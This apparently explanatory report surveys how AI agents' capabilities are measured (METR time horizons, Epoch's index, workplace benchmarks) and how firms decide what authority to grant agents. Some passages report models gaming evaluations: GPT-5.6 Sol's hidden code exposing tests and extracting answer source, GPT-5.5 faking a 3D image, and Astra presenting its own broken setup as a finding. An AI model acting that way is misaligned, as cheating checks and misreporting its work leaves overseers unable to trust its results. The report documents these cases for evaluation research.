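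Some of that acceleration came from changing the test. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that it measures something slightly different. Both sets show faster growth in recent years than over the whole period, which is still good evidence of some acceleration, but the 89-day estimate is much less certain than it looks.

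By then the tasks were also becoming too short to measure the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and the interval in the table shows how uncertain it is. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, for Mythos Preview, METR said 16 hours is about the most it can measure without new tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

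### METR's update of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the revised task set as nearly saturated, and METR knew it needed longer tasks. But timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a single task that took a working month would need 668 hours, more than a quarter of the time that went into the whole original set. Many of those people would also fail, and METR has instead relied on estimates for most of the long tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take at least eight hours.

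Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends heavily on whether METR counts such runs as successes, counts them as failures or discards them. None of these choices is obviously right, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

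On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more tasks with no single correct solution. Growth hasn't slowed on the longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

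The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers, who scored the results, considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

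METR chose tasks of this kind because they bear on whether AI could automate AI research, a question it had taken up two weeks earlier in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Designing an evaluation is a good choice because METR's staff do it for a living and can tell a useful design from one that only looks useful. But the results depend partly on METR's own taste, and another laboratory's researchers might have found something worth keeping. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

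The update makes it harder to show progress as one line on a chart. An agent may be able to finish a week's worth of programming but not come up with a research idea that a specialist would want to use, even though the idea might take fewer hours.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues used a time horizon of one working month, 167 hours, as a landmark. Reaching it from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in the spring of 2026 would take about 3.4 doublings. That is roughly a year at 105 days per doubling, or about two years at seven months per doubling. The faster rate is close to the pace of progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in early 2025 to Mythos Preview.

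Counting from spring 2026, the horizon would therefore reach a month between spring 2027 and spring 2028. The 2025 paper's extrapolation gave mid-2028 to mid-2031. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for Astra, released in September, which is about what the faster rate would have predicted. However, METR changed the tasks in between, so this is an imperfect test of that rate.

The arithmetic depends on the starting point, which METR knows only roughly. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, reaching a one-month horizon would take 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months at the faster rate. If it was 55 hours, it would take only 1.6 doublings, or less than six months. The arithmetic also assumes a 50% success rate. An 80% horizon about five times shorter would need 2.3 more doublings to reach one month, which adds about eight months at the faster rate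 and 16 at the slower one.

The calculation also assumes that growth continues at a constant rate. Growth could slow if companies run short of money, computing power or training tasks, and it could speed up if AI helps with its own development. A further assumption is that a month-long task is just a longer version of a day-long one. A month of real work usually involves changing plans from week to week in response to results, often with colleagues whose views have also changed. The tasks METR used for its original trend involve almost no replanning or collaboration of this kind.

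### What the hours are worth

An obvious objection to the time horizon is that it is measured on tidy tasks, with clear instructions and results that software can score. AI companies can most easily train their models on tasks of this kind. Kwa and colleagues tested whether the tidiness mattered by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent was working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both.

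That is a fair reply. It suggests that an agent's horizon is shorter on messy work but grows at about the same rate. But even the messiest of these tasks had a score that software could compute, so the result doesn't show whether the same holds for work that has no such score. METR's researchers said they couldn't rule out much slower progress on the full range of work that software engineers do.

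The hours also depend on whose time METR counts. In a small experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a horizon of one working month would equal one to four days of work by someone who already knew the project, which matters to a company deciding whether to replace an experienced employee.

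Others object that too few tasks determine the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, and lengthen their horizons without improving them at anything else. METR's revision helped for a while by doubling the number of long tasks, which cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Newer models then reached lengths where there were again only a handful of tasks.

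Researchers can add more tasks without timing thousands of people by inferring how long each task would take a person. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from how well various AI models do on it, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already done. This could be very useful for tasks of ordinary length. For tasks much longer than any that METR has timed, the method would have to assume that the link between difficulty and time stays the same, which nobody has checked.

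METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time t a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian give good reason to doubt this. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, replacing log t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), common to all the AIs, which could rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others. They fitted the curve on some groups of tasks and used it to predict results on the rest. It predicted better than METR's straight line on all 12 of their measures.

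The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The leading models passed through this flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years took relatively little improvement in the models. The flat stretch can't explain the later growth, because the four doublings from 1 hour to 16 hours all lie beyond it, where the curve is close to a straight line.

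The reanalysis also partly supports METR. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability without converting it into hours, and found that these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart is therefore apparently a very good record of how able the models are, even where its hours are misleading. But the extrapolation to a working month depends on those hours, and the data includes no tasks longer than about 30 hours. Beyond that point, the curve could go flat again or turn sharply upwards.

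### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI does without hours altogether. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and two properties of each benchmark, its difficulty and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. In simplified form:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's sharpness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores it has collected.

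Epoch compares models through the benchmarks they share. Suppose an old model took benchmarks A and B, and a new one took B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the two models are. The old model's score on A and the new model's score on C then show how much harder C is than A. With enough of these overlaps, Epoch can put models from different years on one scale, even if they have never taken the same test. Once every leading model scores close to the maximum on an old benchmark, that benchmark has little influence on their ranking, which then depends more on newer ones.

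A point on the index has no everyday meaning, because Epoch doesn't tie the scale to anything outside the benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian note that this is why Epoch can combine many of them. A score of 174 isn't a percentage, and a model at 174 isn't twice as capable as one at 87. Only the differences between scores are informative. Scores behave like logarithms of task length, so a steady rise in points can describe the same progress as an exponential rise in hours.

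Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, and Fable 5.2 scored above even that faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's help with AI research might be speeding up progress, but they rightly treat Fable 5.2's result as only one data point.

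Epoch also changed its statistics that month to estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are more informative than a ranking alone, since a small lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be noise.

Still, a company that wanted an agent to write software might do better to ignore the 99%. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indices for different subjects, using Epoch's scores at the time:

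| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but in software engineering it was three points behind the model it almost certainly beats overall. (Epoch later raised Astra's overall score to 169. The new statistics moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average, so they probably don't account for the whole change.)

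Using a single score assumes that a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at everything. This is roughly true, since the index fits the data, but an agent's usefulness often depends on the exceptions. The index also measures only what its benchmarks test. Hong found that neither of the top two models on the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

This matters all the more because forecasters use ECI scores to estimate time horizons for models METR hasn't tested. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, and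 41 times as long in Google's case. For the best models available on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes.

Naam is right that this gap is too large to ignore, and that it casts doubt on forecasts that treat benchmark hours as hours of real work. But it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the 26.7 hours is an estimate from another index. Part of the gap may come from whose time is counted. OpenAI's staff know their own code, and METR found that people who know the code can be 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If that applied here, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. Real work also includes requests that nobody could have completed, which a well-made benchmark leaves out, and these may explain some of the remaining gap.

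## Whether agents can do work that depends on judgement

Agents probably do better on benchmarks than at work partly because work takes more judgement, which means deciding what matters and what to do when no answer key or fixed rule settles it. Judgement involves several abilities. Suppose the shop that sells kettles gives an agent its inbox, its accounts and one instruction, to look after the business. The agent has to choose a goal, such as investigating the returned kettles or tidying up the product pages. It has to notice what matters, such as the one message in 600 that mentions a burnt hand. It has to trade off values, because a recall would cost £9,000 that the owner can barely afford, but leaving the kettle on sale might hurt somebody. It has to know when to ask the owner, who would want a say in a recall but not in the spelling of a label. It also has to recognise when its own work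 is bad, for example if its notice to customers buries the warning in the fourth paragraph.

An agent might do one of these things well and another badly, so it helps to test them separately. Choosing the goal is hard to test because most benchmarks begin by stating it. *AutoBuddy* (2026) instead generates a fictional company with staff, access rights, emails, calendars and files, along with a set of tasks that need doing. The agent gets one employee's workspace and must discover those tasks before it can do them. A computer can then score discovery, but only against that set of tasks, so an agent that spotted something more useful to do would probably get no credit for it.

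Noticing what matters gets harder as the amount of irrelevant material grows. When experts write a test, they usually build its environment around the task, so most of the files in it are relevant. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares this to a case in a job interview, and instead builds the company before anyone sets a task. Agents that had everything an employee could see met 68.0% of the criteria, compared with 76.7% in environments that experts had built for the task. This drop of 8.7 percentage points is real but modest, so finding the relevant material is probably not where agents are weakest.

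Agents seem to have more trouble asking at the right time, judging by their guesses on OSWorld 2.0. Even an agent like Astra, which can wait for an answer before making a consequential decision, must itself judge which decisions are consequential.

### Why training reaches judgement less easily

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can easily check whether a refund reached the right account, but nobody can write a similar check for whether a shop was right to recall a kettle, because nobody will ever learn how many injuries the recall prevented.

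Other decisions do produce a result, though much later. A year's profit is a good score for a shopkeeper, but if it depends on 20,000 small decisions of about equal importance, each one accounts for only about one twenty-thousandth of the variation in profit. The number of attempts needed to detect the effect of one decision grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions. A lesson that takes 100 attempts to learn on a 20-step task could take 100,000 attempts in the shop, each a year long. A simulator can run those years quickly, but the agent then learns to run the simulated shop, which may differ from a real one.

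Good decisions also depend on things that nobody has written down. A shop owner, for example, knows that her supplier always blames the courier and that the last recall nearly closed the shop. Even in software, where people write down a great deal, METR's contractors were far slower than the people who maintained the code.

When a task has no answer key, developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the same function as in METR's formula. The agent trains on those scores. Alternatively, an expert writes a rubric listing what good work should do, and another model marks the agent's work against it.

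Both methods teach some judgement, and are probably a large part of why current models can write a decent apology to a customer. But they reward whatever looks good to the marker. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D image that GPT-5.5 faked. To catch the fake, a marker had to open the project and inspect the geometry. An AI marker that can't reliably use the software won't do that, so it has the same blind spot as the agent it is marking.

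### Prediction and judgement

In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb split a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, such as how likely a refund claim is to be honest. They use judgement in a narrower sense, to mean deciding what each possible outcome is worth. They expected AI to make prediction cheaper and so make human judgement more valuable, just as cheaper coffee raises the demand for sugar.

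Suppose a customer says that a £40 kettle arrived broken, and the shop has no way of checking. Paying a false claim loses the shop £40. Refusing an honest one loses it L pounds on balance, because the customer won't come back. If q is the probability that the claim is honest, paying is the better choice when

q × L > (1 − q) × 40

which means whenever q is above 40 / (40 + L). An owner who puts L at £60 should pay any claim with more than a 40% chance of being honest. If she cares more about her reputation and puts L at £360, the threshold drops to 10%. A claim with a 30% chance of being honest therefore gets a refusal at £60 and a refund at £360. A better prediction program would estimate q more accurately, but it wouldn't tell her anything about L.

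However, a machine can learn L as well. If the owner has ruled on 5,000 past claims and generally paid those with more than a 10% chance of being honest, L must be about 40 × 0.9 / 0.1 = £360, even if she has never put a figure on it. Agrawal and colleagues accept that machines can learn judgement in this way. They discuss self-driving cars, whose makers recorded what human drivers did instead of assigning a value to every outcome on the road.

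Past decisions are an imperfect guide. The owner made some of the 5,000 rulings when she was tired or cross, and none of them covers a burnt hand if no customer has burnt one before. The rulings also go out of date when the shop's finances change. Language models partly make up for these limits because their training text includes a vast number of other people's decisions, many about faulty products, so an agent has something to draw on the first time a customer reports a burnt hand.

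The economists' distinction between prediction and judgement therefore limits AI less than it first appears to. Much of what people ordinarily call judgement is, in their terms, prediction with very little data. Recognising a cluttered chart, for example, means predicting how a reader will react to it. The owner's right to decide what she wants, and how much of that decision to delegate, is the part of judgement that no amount of data removes.

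### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI agents could do tasks from his own job. *How close is AI to taking my job* explains that benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same bottlenecks, so it could be more useful to choose tasks people regularly do at work and keep checking how well AI does them. AI failed all of Ho's tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

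Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded the idea in *We tried to automate Epoch*, giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. A rubric listed what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

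Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier items in the rubric, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, the models came up with promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

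In one of those experiments, a pilot study of other models, Astra set the token budget too low. The budget limits how much text each model can produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would suspect the set-up after seeing so many blanks, but Astra presented them as a key finding about what the models could do.

Raising a token budget is trivial, and Astra is easily good enough at programming to look for answers that had been cut off, but it didn't suspect its own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes another case of agents falling short, this time at inventing a method for training AI. The agents' best effort achieved 15% of the improvement from a method devised by people.

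Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model produced a chart so crowded with information that it communicated very little. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Across the 11 tasks, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at designing informative experiments, interpreting results and picking up a pattern from examples. This is roughly what one would expect if judgement is harder to train.

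Newer models also fell short of the employee standard in the retest that Hong published on 17 November, but this is weaker evidence of a lasting barrier than it sounds. A model that went from 65% to 95% would still fail, so failing alone doesn't show whether the new models had improved. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task before the October results, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks as AI masters them, the results will show AI failing until it can do nearly all of them.

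### Professional work with a written brief

In larger tests, agents are given a brief and graded on the work they submit. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses professional tasks collected from more than 250 experts. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects, and OpenAI built GDPval from the work of employees in large industries.

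| Test | Tasks | Who or what marks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 in 55 subfields, based on experts' own projects | software, using a reference answer or a rubric |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects | people, who decide whether a client would accept the work |
| GDPval | 1,320 from 44 occupations in nine sectors | experts, who compare it with a professional's work without knowing which is which |

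For Agents' Last Exam, experts upload past projects that took them days or weeks. Engineers turn each project into a task on a virtual computer, and other experts check the reference answer and the marking. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame and matching the colours. In June 2026, the best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored less than 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest. The average across the main combinations on the hardest tier was below 1%. The overall scores that Astra and its successor reached later in the year suggest fast progress, but they don't show how many of the hardest tasks either model completed.

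Sun and colleagues describe these tasks as requiring professional judgement, but their rules limit the kind of judgement involved. The researchers reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no objective way to mark it, but accept a task to rebuild an existing role-playing game because software can compare the new maps and characters with the originals. An agent can therefore do very well by choosing good methods, without deciding what is worth making.

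GDPval has a similar limit. Its tasks are realistic, and a typical one takes a professional seven to nine hours. But *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of work in healthcare and finance, notes that expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's 220 public tasks as well specified, so for most of them somebody had already decided what the employer needed.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 12.4% on GDPval. By December 2025, experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as a professional's or better on most of the tasks, and Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that it was about 11 times as fast as a professional, at less than 1% of the cost. That result, now a year old, was impressive, but it is hard to say exactly how impressive. The experts agreed with each other in only about 71% of their comparisons, and no test can measure judgement very precisely where professionals disagree about what good work is. The Center for AI Safety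 notes that GDPval's automated grader agrees with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

Agents look much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects include animation, architecture, audio, 3D design and web applications. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports July 2026 results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. Better scaffolds may account for part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety now runs each model in the strongest scaffold available for its family.

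A low score on this index isn't always a sign of poor judgement. In the first round, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. An agent may judge videos well but be unable to export one properly. The index measures skill with visual software as much as judgement, which is probably one reason its scores are so far below GDPval's.

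### Simulated colleagues and small businesses

These tests all end when the agent hands in its work, so it never has to deal with the later effects of its decisions, as someone running a shop does. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) argues that the tests therefore can't show whether an agent keeps track of hundreds of connected tasks, recovers from unexpected failures or uses its own history to make better decisions later.

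Some researchers have simulated whole workplaces to get closer to this. *CoworkerBench* (2026) places an agent among simulated colleagues, and one of its tasks follows a financial analyst's day. If a language model plays the colleagues freely, one may mention an important fact in one run and omit it in the next, so two agents don't face the same test. In ORGWorld, another simulated organisation, people follow prewritten scripts. TeachArena regenerates a simulated reply if it fails a check. Scripts make the runs comparable, but good employees ask many questions that a script's author didn't expect, and a scripted colleague can't say much in response.

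Running a business is a useful test of an agent's judgement because everyone understands profit as a score. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, with real stock and real customers. When someone offered it $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and lost money. Newer models did better later that year, partly because Anthropic made the agent follow fixed procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them. Rules can evidently replace some judgement.

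Simulations allow many more attempts. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine over many days. It can make fairly steady progress because a sensible stock order pays for itself within a week. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a harder test of the same kind, the agent runs a simulated company and has to coordinate prices, product development, operations and sales to large customers. It can't see some of the facts that affect the company, its feedback is noisy, and the market keeps changing. It also has to make large investments that pay back only much later, so a good policy may look wrong for months.

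Agents did worse in CEO-Bench when they ran inside Claude Code and Codex, two scaffolds designed mainly for programming, and they took fewer turns per simulated day. A possible explanation is that a programming agent learns to stop when the task is done, while someone running a company always has more to look into. If so, some of what looks like poor business judgement may be a habit that comes from the scaffold.

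### What close observers have seen

Scores rarely show how an agent goes wrong, so descriptions from people who watched one closely are valuable. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't find the upper limit of its ability. But the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

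Choosing the wrong measure is a particularly harmful mistake because every later step can be competent and still make things worse. If the kettle shop's agent chooses to judge its work by messages answered per hour, it may answer them faster every week while the customers get angrier. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. It called the evaluation preliminary, and its remark about measures rests on a single task.

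METR also assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for the two models, lists the tests, including one called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the model would speed up the company's research in line with current trends. That conclusion is about the overall pace of research and doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 had become any better at choosing what to measure.

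In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, tried Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work. He first asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console, for which there were no public instructions as far as he could tell. On its first try, Fable worked out how to change the key colours by studying the keyboard's two control apps, and then wrote six games that suited the very limited hardware.

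Mollick then told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell people who sell equipment to local governments about parks and water projects before these went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. It asked Mollick's permission before requesting any public records, which shows good judgement about when to ask. It estimated the chance of success at 20–40%.

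Mollick would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped the trial before Fable dealt with any customers, because he worried that it would take their money and give them nothing good in return. The trial is therefore good evidence that Fable can choose a plausible goal, but it didn't test whether Fable can run a company.

In the most revealing trial, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a poetry course in a way that was fun. W. H. Auden had taught the notoriously hard course at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Fable covered all 35 major works on Auden's list, and had other agents criticise every word and check the claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, a 15-week website with tests. When he complained, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. It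 also wrote confident interpretations of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them.

Fable fixed each of these problems within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but neither it nor, apparently, its team of critics had noticed any of them. Mollick isn't sure how much of this was due to weakness in the model, and how much to a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted. His doubt is fair, since a human web designer with the same brief might also have built something dull, but a designer asked for something fun would probably have wondered about the tests.

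In his last trial, Mollick asked for original research on entrepreneurship. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the result "actually interesting and useful". Mollick ran these trials himself, choosing the tasks and judging the results. Still, they suggest that an agent can now show a weakness in judgement while doing work that is expert in almost every other respect, and that a person who notices what is wrong can get it fixed with very little effort.

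### A fixed gap or a rising level

The evidence fits two readings. Judgement may lag behind other abilities by a fixed gap, or it may be rising with everything else. The two are easier to reconcile than they look. Take the formula behind Epoch's index and suppose that tasks needing judgement are harder than tasks with checkable answers by a constant 2 units (an invented figure, with the sharpness a set to 1):

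| Model's capability | Score on checkable tasks | Score on tasks needing judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% |

The gap in scores shrinks from 38 points to about 2 even though the gap in difficulty stays the same. A fixed gap in difficulty delays the point at which agents can do work that depends on judgement, but doesn't prevent them from reaching it. The gap would matter much more if agents' judgement improved more slowly than their other abilities, because it would then keep growing.

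There is strong evidence that agents are getting better at work that depends on judgement. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months, and GPT-5.2 scored several times as high as GPT-4o on GDPval. AI failed all of Ho's tasks in February, and by October Epoch had started to automate part of its chart-making. Epoch also tests models on Slay the Spire, a card game in which an early mistake can cause a loss much later. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting they win at most 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

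Models can therefore learn to make trade-offs when the feedback comes late. But Slay the Spire has a clear way to win and can be played thousands of times, while a company can't rerun a product recall to see how a different decision would have turned out.

There are also signs that judgement is improving more slowly than other abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautions that work whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. METR's November results, which were much weaker on open-ended tasks, are consistent with this. By contrast, an earlier METR analysis of nine benchmarks, in areas from scientific reasoning to self-driving, found roughly similar rates of improvement in all of them. However, those areas mostly have results that are easy to score, so the analysis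 provides little evidence about judgement.

Agents' judgement is clearly improving, but probably more slowly than their programming or mathematics. If so, dates that forecasters extrapolate from coding tasks will be too early for jobs that depend on judgement, though nobody has measured by how much. Measuring this would require testing several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks, including those that models have already mastered, with graders who don't know whether a model or a person did the work.

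## What decides whether an agent is given authority

Even an agent with perfect scores on every test of judgement needs someone to give it the authority to act. Companies treat people the same way. A new accountant may be capable of approving a £50,000 payment on her first day and still need a director's signature. Before letting an agent act alone, an organisation has to consider how much harm a rare mistake could do, how much it would cost to check the agent's work, who would be liable for a mistake, and whether anyone could undo it.

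### The arithmetic of one decision

Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision with probability e, and each wrong decision costs C. A person could review every decision first, which costs r each time and catches a share d of the mistakes. The review is worth paying for when

e × d × C > r

In an example with invented figures, one agent decides refunds for the kettle shop and another refuses loans for a bank. A clerk takes three minutes to check a refund, and a loan officer takes half an hour to check a loan refusal. Reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes in both cases.

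| | Refund | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is wrong | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of a wrong decision | £40 | £3,000 |
| Expected loss without review | £0.80 | £60 |
| Loss that a review prevents | £0.72 | £54 |
| Cost of a review | £1 | £20 |
| Cheaper choice | let the agent act | review every refusal |
| Error rate at which review just pays for itself | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The two agents are equally accurate, but only the shop should let its agent act alone. Ability still matters, because the bank could stop reviewing its agent's decisions if the error rate fell below 0.7%. But the bank would have trouble measuring that rate. It discovers a wrongly granted loan when the customer stops paying, but a customer who is wrongly refused goes elsewhere, and the bank never learns that they would have repaid.

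The answer also depends on who loses the £3,000. Suppose the bank loses only £300 in interest, and the applicant loses the rest by borrowing at a worse rate. A review then saves the bank £5.40 and costs it £20, so a bank that cared only about its own money would stop reviewing unless the law made it compensate applicants in full.

Companies generally can't pass this responsibility to the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. European data protection law also restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

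A mistake costs less if it can be undone, provided that somebody notices it. If an appeal costs the bank £200 and appeals correct half of the wrong refusals, the average cost of a mistake falls from £3,000 to £1,600, and reviewing every refusal is still worthwhile. If appeals correct 90%, the average falls to £480, and the bank can rely on appeals instead.

But the average number of mistakes doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. If a bank refuses 10,000 loans a year and its mistakes are independent, it might get about 200 wrong, at a cost of £600,000, with little variation from year to year. Suppose instead that the agent is normally perfect but has a 2% chance each year of misreading a rule in a way that makes every refusal wrong. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but a bad year would cost £30 million. A hundred copies of one agent may well all misread the same rule at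 once, which a hundred loan officers are unlikely to do.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for ExxonMobil, where all six work. They rate each system twice, once for what it can do (C1 to C5) and once for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5).

| Level | What the system can do | What the company lets it do |
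|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Carry out one small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or some other protection |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
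| 5 | Run a whole operation for a long time | Make and carry out decisions under a policy that people set beforehand |

The first rating limits how high the second can be. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at a given permission level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the application.

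ExxonMobil gives two working systems authority one level below their ability. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan the whole repair (C4), but a person approves the consequential steps (A3) because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but may only advise (A2), because its conclusions are hard to check against known facts and choosing a wrongly sized part can't be undone once the part is at the bottom of a well.

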